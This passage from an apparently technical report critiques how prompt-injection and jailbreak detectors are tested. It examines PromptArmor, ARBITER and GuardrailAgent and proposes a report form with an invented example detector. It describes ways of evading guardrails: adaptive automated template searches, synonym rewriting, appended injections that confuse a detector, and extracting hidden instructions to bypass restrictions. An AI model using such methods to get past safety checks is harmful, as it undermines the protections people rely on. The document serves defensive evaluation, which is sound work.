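Because a model may respond differently each time, the draft recommends repeating runs and reporting all the outcomes. Under the draft, testers choose the number of runs and should state what the agent and the product remember between them. Clearing all memory makes runs comparable but disadvantages a product that learns from an attacker's earlier attempts. If that memory is kept, the order of the attacks affects the results.

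### No duty to adapt

The June draft doesn't require an attacker to revise attacks for each product. If a vendor claims protection against advanced attacks, the draft says a sufficiently skilled tester "may" check the claim. Its examples of such attacks include multi-stage attacks and tools that change their behaviour after gaining trust. A tester could prepare all of these in advance and run them unchanged on every product.

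The draft lists probing a guardrail's sensitivity as a form of reconnaissance, and suggests testing whether the product detects this without blocking curious users. It does not require testers to find and exploit the product's weak points themselves.

Another provision may even discourage adaptation. Under it, testers should avoid building a set of test cases that "overfits to one vendor architecture". This is good advice when every product faces the same set, because attacks tailored to one vendor's product would make its competitors look better. An adaptive test avoids that unfairness by tailoring attacks to each product.

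SecureIQLab comes slightly closer to testing against attackers who adapt. Its testers combine automated scripts with manual work, included for "creativity and evasive techniques", and run each test case several times. In one scenario, an attacker extracts the system's hidden instructions and uses them to get past its restrictions, which is a limited form of adaptation. But the plan describes its test cases as predefined, and it doesn't require testers to revise an attack that failed or set a number of attempts. If the manual testers spend a day on one product and an hour on another, the results won't be comparable, and the report may not disclose the difference in effort.

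*The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026) introduces a proposal from Cisco's security research group for continuous independent assurance. The proposal explores how adaptive testing could support better security decisions, and covers the research needed to find out what works and what it would cost to sustain. Cost is a serious obstacle for a lab with 18 products to test, because the lab can reuse a fixed test set but has to start a new adaptive search for each product.

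### What antivirus rules can supply

Most of AMTSO's rules on testers' conduct also work for guardrail tests with little change. A tester can announce a plan, disclose funding, record settings and check that every attack works. Publishing these details helps readers recognise a bad test, though it doesn't guarantee that the test is good.

The antivirus process for resolving disputes needs some adjustment for AI security products. When an antivirus vendor disputes a sample, both sides can run the same file again, but an attack prompt may work only some of the time. If it succeeds in one run out of five, three reruns will all fail about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and the vendor may conclude that the tester made a mistake. The tester should keep full records of the original success and agree with the vendor in advance on how many reruns to do and what they would prove.

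Antivirus sampling methods apply only partly to AI security products. An antivirus lab can collect malware that is infecting computers this month and estimate how much of it each product stops. The estimate is useful for a while because the same program, or a close variant, reaches many victims. The same method works for jailbreaks that people copy from websites, and an operator can use it to estimate what share of everyday attempts a detector will catch.

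An attacker with a particular target can write a prompt for one detector and rewrite it when it fails, so no collection will contain the final version before the attacker uses it. Antivirus vendors face a similar problem with malware built for a single victim, and AMTSO has had guidelines on testing protection against targeted attacks since 2016. But a prompt is much easier to change than a program, which must still run afterwards. A language model can produce dozens of rewordings in minutes, as the automated searches against published detectors did.

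Equal treatment also has to be defined differently in an adaptive test. A malware lab can give every product the same files, but adaptive attackers will send each product different prompts, so the tester has to keep the attackers' access, number of attempts, starting material and stopping rule the same for every product. Human testers also improve with practice, so if one team attacks 18 products in alphabetical order, the last vendor faces a more experienced attacker than the first. Varying the order between teams would spread this effect across the products. A test plan under AMTSO's Standard could disclose all of these conditions without revealing any prompts, so the Standard's approach to notice does not prevent an adaptive test.

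### Who decides what gets published

SecureIQLab keeps editorial control over its public reports, though vendors can dispute their results. If its testers find a new vulnerability, the vendor gets time to fix it before the lab makes it public. AMTSO's draft also lets testers withhold details that would help attackers. The new NSS Labs sells confidential tests to buyers, vendors and service providers, so the public may never see the results.

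Outside evaluators of AI models usually depend more on the company they are evaluating than antivirus labs do. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company gives six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's staff can therefore see much more than an antivirus lab that buys a product and tests it from outside, but the lab doesn't need anyone's approval for its wording. A redaction may be justified if the passage would help attackers, but readers can judge its effect only if the report marks the redaction and gives the general reason for it.

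## Checking published detector claims

Readers can audit a published evaluation without running the detector by checking what the developers attacked, whether the test data overlapped with the data used to build the detector, how many harmless inputs it blocked, whether any attack adapted to it, what it costs to run, and who ran the test. In all three papers below, the developers tested their own systems and, to their credit, reported false positives.

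### PromptArmor's adaptive attack

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) protect agents from prompt injection by having a general-purpose language model look for planted instructions in each tool output the agent reads. Software deletes whatever the model finds, and the agent carries on. They tested this on AgentDojo's 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, using four well-known attack templates. With GPT-4.1 as the guard, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of the injections and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool outputs. No attacks succeeded, while 54.5% did without a defence.

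The scoring was strict, because a scenario counted as broken if any of the four templates worked. The reported success rate of 0.08% with o4-mini as the guard doesn't fit this rule, since it would be half a scenario out of 629. It is probably an average over the four templates. The false positive rate applies to each tool output, so if errors were independent, an agent that reads ten outputs would lose some legitimate text in about 5.5% of its tasks.

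GPT-4.1 may have seen AgentDojo during training. To check, Shi and colleagues gave it the beginning of each sample and compared its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% of samples met their criterion for memorisation. They also point out that PromptArmor works with GPT-3.5, which came out before AgentDojo. But GPT-3.5 missed 15.7% of injections and flagged 11.2% of clean outputs, so its results don't rule out the possibility that familiarity with the benchmark lowered the newer models' error rates.

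For the adaptive test, Shi and colleagues used AgentVigil, an automated attack from Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025). Five people worked on both papers. AgentVigil starts with a collection of known templates, has a language model rewrite the most promising ones, and favours those that succeed on many tasks. Shi and colleagues ran the search once against the undefended agent and once against the agent with PromptArmor, and kept the five best templates from each run.

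| Templates from the search against | Success with no defence | Success with PromptArmor | Injections PromptArmor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 70.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Agent with PromptArmor | 37.0% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

The second search did not work well. PromptArmor missed fewer of the resulting templates, and they were also weaker against the undefended agent. The likely reason is that the attacker learned only whether each attack had succeeded, not whether PromptArmor had flagged it, and almost none succeeded. Wang, Siu and colleagues warn that such sparse feedback can make the search random. AgentVigil's rewriting steps, such as shortening and rephrasing, are also general-purpose, so only the scores could have steered the search towards PromptArmor's weak points.

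Shi and colleagues do not state the attacker's budget. In AgentVigil's own test on AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini wrote three new templates in each of ten rounds. The starting collection succeeded 63% of the time, and the search raised this to only 71%. If Shi and colleagues used similar settings, their attacker would have had 30 new templates to use across all scenarios, whereas Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts on each scenario. An attacker can succeed with far fewer than 800 attempts. In *BrowseSafe++*, up to 64 attempts per task raised the success rate against an agent running on GPT-5.5 from 0.5% to 65%.

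PromptArmor also doesn't report the number of scenarios in its adaptive test. The percentages for the second search don't fit 629 scenarios, but they would fit 108 successes and 1 success out of 292. In that case, even this attacker's true success rate against PromptArmor could be as high as 1.9%.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) interprets a similar result more cautiously. Its adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack (4.2%), and the paper says the low figure "may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense". Shi and colleagues conclude that PromptArmor is robust against strong adaptive attacks, but their test doesn't show this. Their results for the four known templates don't show it either, because attacks on MELON succeeded only 3.2% of the time in the same comparison, and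 Nasr and colleagues later attacked it successfully in 95% of cases.

Later work has tested PromptArmor on new cases, but not on ones adapted to it. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 7.5% of attacks succeeded with PromptArmor and 17.5% with no defence, and the agent kept 90% of its usefulness. The reported percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, three attacks succeeded with PromptArmor and seven without it, and chance could explain the difference. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* ran adaptive attacks on seven defences, but PromptArmor wasn't one of them.

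Shi and colleagues can fairly claim that PromptArmor, with a recent model as its guard, stops well-known injection templates on AgentDojo and raises few false alarms there. We don't yet know how well it would do against an attacker who sees its verdicts.

### ARBITER's "out-of-domain" test

ARBITER, a guard model with eight billion parameters, writes out the most innocent and the most harmful reading of a prompt, compares them and gives a verdict. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained one version on WildGuardMix and tested it on WildJailbreak, which they call out-of-domain. That version caught 96% of the 2,000 harmful prompts and flagged 16 of the 210 harmless ones.

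WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak both contain prompts made with a program called WildTeaming. For both datasets, the program extracted jailbreak tactics from two collections of real chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and combined several tactics in each new prompt. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced the program and used it to make WildJailbreak. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with that paper, used it to make about 31,500 of WildGuardMix's training prompts. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) calls WildGuardMix the "sister dataset" of WildJailbreak.

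The test does differ from the training data, though. Its harmful requests come from HarmBench, whereas GPT-4 wrote most of the requests behind WildGuardMix's jailbreaks. WildJailbreak also replaced common openings with synonyms and kept only attacks that worked on at least one of several weak models. The test therefore shows that ARBITER recognises familiar tactics when they are used with new requests, but not how it handles tactics from elsewhere. HarmBench also has only about 200 requests of the kind used, so each one appears in about ten test prompts on average, and the 2,000 prompts provide less evidence than 2,000 independent ones would.

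Here are the results of the same version of ARBITER on all five test sets in the paper:

| Test set | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (its own test prompts) | 86.3% | 6.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 96.2% | 7.6% |
| XSTest | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| ToxicChat | 87.9% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 92.2% | 38.5% |

ARBITER's recall was ten points higher on the supposedly unfamiliar WildJailbreak than on WildGuardMix's test prompts, so WildJailbreak was not a harder test. XSTest is not entirely new to ARBITER either, because Rao and colleagues modelled some of WildGuardMix's harmless prompts on XSTest's ten categories.

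The result on AEGIS2.0 is the most worrying, since ARBITER flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts. Different labelling rules may explain part of this. A version trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged only 13.5% of them, perhaps because it had learned that dataset's rules. A buyer whose rules resemble those of AEGIS2.0 would still get the false alarms.

Islam and colleagues report a precision of 99.2% for ARBITER on WildJailbreak, but that figure depends on the test set having nearly ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. If attacks made up 1% of traffic and the error rates stayed the same, only about 11% of ARBITER's alarms would be for attacks. ARBITER raised 16 false alarms on 210 harmless prompts, so its actual false positive rate could be between about 5% and 12%. The harmless set is also far too small to measure recall at a 0.5% false positive rate, which would allow only one false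 alarm.

The paper does several things well. It reports error rates that are unflattering to ARBITER, repeats its main experiments with three random seeds, and discloses how much the reasoning step slows ARBITER, which takes 0.66 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a comparable model without that step. The comparison with AprielGuard, another guard model, is also informative, because the two have almost the same recall on WildJailbreak and AprielGuard flagged 31% of the harmless prompts. But the robustness tests use only fixed prompts, so they don't show how well ARBITER holds up against an attacker who adapts to it.

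Calling the WildJailbreak test "out-of-domain" is therefore too strong. It would be more accurate to say that ARBITER catches 96% of jailbreaks made from new requests by the generator that produced much of its training data.

### GuardrailAgent's revised benign set

*GuardrailAgent* describes a system that searches about 2,400 known jailbreaks for ones resembling the user's prompt. It then compares the prompt with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks. If the prompt passes, the system checks the main model's answer against about 900 known jailbreak answers.

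The paper's headline detection rates, 93.1% from the prompt alone and 93.9% overall, are for one main model, ChatGLM3-6B. The 93.9% is the average over nine attack methods with 160 prompts each. It excludes the WildJailbreak prompts, of which the system caught 87.5%. If the developers used all 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts, the detection rate across all the attack prompts would be about 90%. The paper also describes WildJailbreak as jailbreaks written by real users, but a program wrote them.

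At least seven of the nine attack methods appear in the system's store of prompts or in the papers it summarises. The system is supposed to work this way, so the test fairly measures how well it recognises known techniques, but it can't measure how the system would handle unpublished ones.

In a separate experiment on learning, the developers started with an empty store and added each attack that the prompt check missed but the answer check caught. The prompt check's detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. Most of the attack methods reuse a template, so one stored example helps catch other prompts from the same method. Detection improved much less on TAP and PAIR, which write more varied prompts.

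The most useful result comes from a subset of jailbreaks that worked on the undefended model. The system caught 88.5% of these and missed 11.5%, nearly twice the 6.1% miss rate implied by the headline figure. The answer check added only about two percentage points. Few papers report results for such a subset, and this one deserves credit for doing so even though the result is less impressive.

The system flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. The paper calls these prompts a "revised" benign dataset but doesn't explain what changed. The developers may only have corrected a few labels or removed duplicates. But if they removed prompts that the system had wrongly flagged, the rate would be artificially low. They should publish the earlier version or list the changes.

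The prompts were also easy. The developers asked ChatGPT for "legal and unharmful" prompts and got requests such as a short email to a professor about a deadline. Only 100 prompts involved role-play, which is common in jailbreaks. The paper does not report how many of the 16 false alarms came from those 100, but both of its published examples did. If all 16 did, the system flagged 16% of the harmless role-play prompts.

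Removing stored prompts that aren't jailbreaks would probably reduce false alarms. In those two examples, a request for a coding exercise matched a stored "jailbreak" that asks the model to act as a coding mentor, and a request for a day's itinerary in Rome matched one about planning an adventure trip. Both stored prompts come from the collection by Shen and colleagues, in which Piet and colleagues found many prompts that weren't jailbreaks.

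Two attacks targeted the detector, but only its prompt check. In one, the developers added five standard prompt injections to the end of the jailbreaks to make the detector give an uncertain verdict. The most effective injection lowered the detection rate from 93.1% to 85.9%, which roughly doubled the share of missed prompts. The developers argue that the added text distorted the jailbreaks and did not manipulate the detector. That distinction doesn't matter to an attacker if the jailbreak still works, and the paper doesn't report how many did. The developers didn't revise the five injections after seeing the results.

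The other attack used the synonym replacement described earlier, for up to 20 rounds per prompt. The attacker saw how closely a prompt resembled the store but got no feedback from the second check, which was based on research papers. Of 1,440 rewritten prompts, 232 got past the store, 48 got past both checks and 20 produced a jailbreak, which gives the reported success rate of 1.4%. The original prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time, so an attacker who tried both versions would have succeeded on between 4.9% and 6.3% of prompts.

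Cost may be the largest obstacle for an operator. A harmless request passes through every stage, which takes about ten seconds and costs $0.009. At a million requests a day, that is about $9,000 a day.

### A report form with an invented example

The form below has fields for the details that were hard to find in these papers. The detector, SampleGuard, and all the entries and results are invented.

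| Condition | Entry for SampleGuard |
|---|---|
| Versions and date | SampleGuard 2.1 with model X, tested in October 2026 |
| Tester and funding | Outside lab; the maker paid but could not edit the report |
| Attack check | Every attack worked on model X with the detector off |
| Overlap check | Search for near-copies between tuning data and test data |
| Harmless prompts | 20,000 from ordinary traffic, 300 that resemble attacks |
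| Thresholds | Default for rows 1 to 3, strict for rows 4 to 6 |
| Adaptive attacker | A program that knows the design, sees verdicts only and has 500 queries per request |
| What counts as a break | A usable harmful answer; two people checked each one |
| Running cost | 0.05 seconds per prompt |
| Not tested | Human attackers, prompt injection, languages other than English |

| Row | Test | Result | Sentence the maker may use |
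|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known attacks | 1,920 of 2,000 flagged (96%) | "Flags 96% of the prompts on a list of published jailbreaks." |
| 2 | Known attacks without near-copies | 728 of 800 flagged (91%) | "Flags 91% of published jailbreaks that don't closely match each other or its tuning data." |
| 3 | Attacks from five unseen sources | 370 of 500 flagged (74%); 52% to 92% by source | "Flags 74% of jailbreaks from five sources not used to build it, at a setting that also flags 3% of ordinary requests." |
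| 4 | Same attacks at a 0.5% false positive rate | 290 of 500 flagged (58%); 33% to 80% by source | "Flags 58% of those jailbreaks at a setting that flags one ordinary request in 200." |
| 5 | Harmless prompts that resemble attacks | 36 of 300 flagged (12%) | "At that setting, flags about one in eight harmless requests that look like attacks." |
| 6 | Adaptive attacker with 500 queries | No break on 20 of 100 requests (20%) | "Withstood an automated attacker with 500 queries on 20% of requests." |

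None of the rows supports a brochure claim such as "SampleGuard blocks 96% of jailbreaks". Row 1 comes closest, but it covers only one list of published prompts. To claim that SampleGuard "stops new attacks", the maker would have to include at least the figures and conditions in row 3. The claim "robust against determined attackers" contradicts row 6, where the program broke 80 of the 100 requests. To call SampleGuard the best on the market, the maker would have to test its competitors at the same false positive rate.

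Reading the rows in order helps explain the fall from 96% to 20%. Removing near-copies lowers the figure by 5 points, unfamiliar sources lower it by 17, and the stricter threshold lowers it by 16. The last 38 points are harder to interpret because row 6 counts something different. In rows 1 to 4 each prompt is a separate test, but in row 6 a request counts in SampleGuard's favor only if all 500 attempts fail. The 95% interval for that 20% runs from about 13% to 29%.

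How a paper defines a successful attack can change the result as much as the choice of attacker. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 41% of the time when they only had to influence the agent's answer, and 8% when they had to make the agent change something in an application.

### What a small team can afford

Rows 1 and 2 need only public lists, a script that finds near-copies, and enough queries to check that the attacks still work. Most teams with real traffic can also fill in rows 4 and 5, because they only have to read the prompts that the detector flags. If a detector flags ten of 2,000 harmless prompts, its measured false positive rate is 0.5%, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 0.9%. That range is wide, but the sample is large enough to identify a detector that flags 3% of harmless prompts.

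Row 3 takes more work because someone has to find and validate recent attacks. A hundred prompts from several sources is a reasonable start. If the detector caught 74 of them, its recall on similar prompts would probably be between 65% and 82%. A team that can't get enough attacks from unseen sources can still measure recall at the strict threshold on the attacks from row 2, provided it reports the substitution.

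Row 6 is the most expensive. A test of 100 requests with 500 queries each takes up to 50,000 queries, and the control run with the detector off takes about as many again. Running ARBITER 50,000 times would take about nine hours on one graphics processor. Running GuardrailAgent that often would cost $300 to $450, not including the main model and the attacker's model. The weeks of skilled work needed to build an attack program and find out why it fails would probably cost more than the computing.

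A smaller version of the test might use 20 requests, 100 queries for each, and an afternoon of attacks by hand. If the attack program breaks 9 of the 20, the team has good evidence that the detector is not robust, and a larger test would only estimate the success rate more precisely. If it breaks none, the result is only weak support for a claim of robustness, because the program's true success rate could still be as high as 14% and a better program might do much better.

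A team that skips a row has to leave some claims out:

| Row skipped | What the team must not claim |
|---|---|
| 2 | That the result applies beyond the particular list |
| 3 | That the detector catches "new", "unseen" or "zero-day" attacks |
| 4 | That it catches more attacks than a competitor, or is practical for ordinary traffic |
| 5 | That it can tell attacks from harmless requests that resemble them |
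| 6 | That it is "robust" or "secure", or stops attackers who adapt |

A team that runs the smaller version of row 6 should report the number of requests and queries next to the result, for example "no breaks on 20 requests with 100 queries each". It should also keep skipped rows on the form and mark them "not tested", so that buyers can ask for the missing results.
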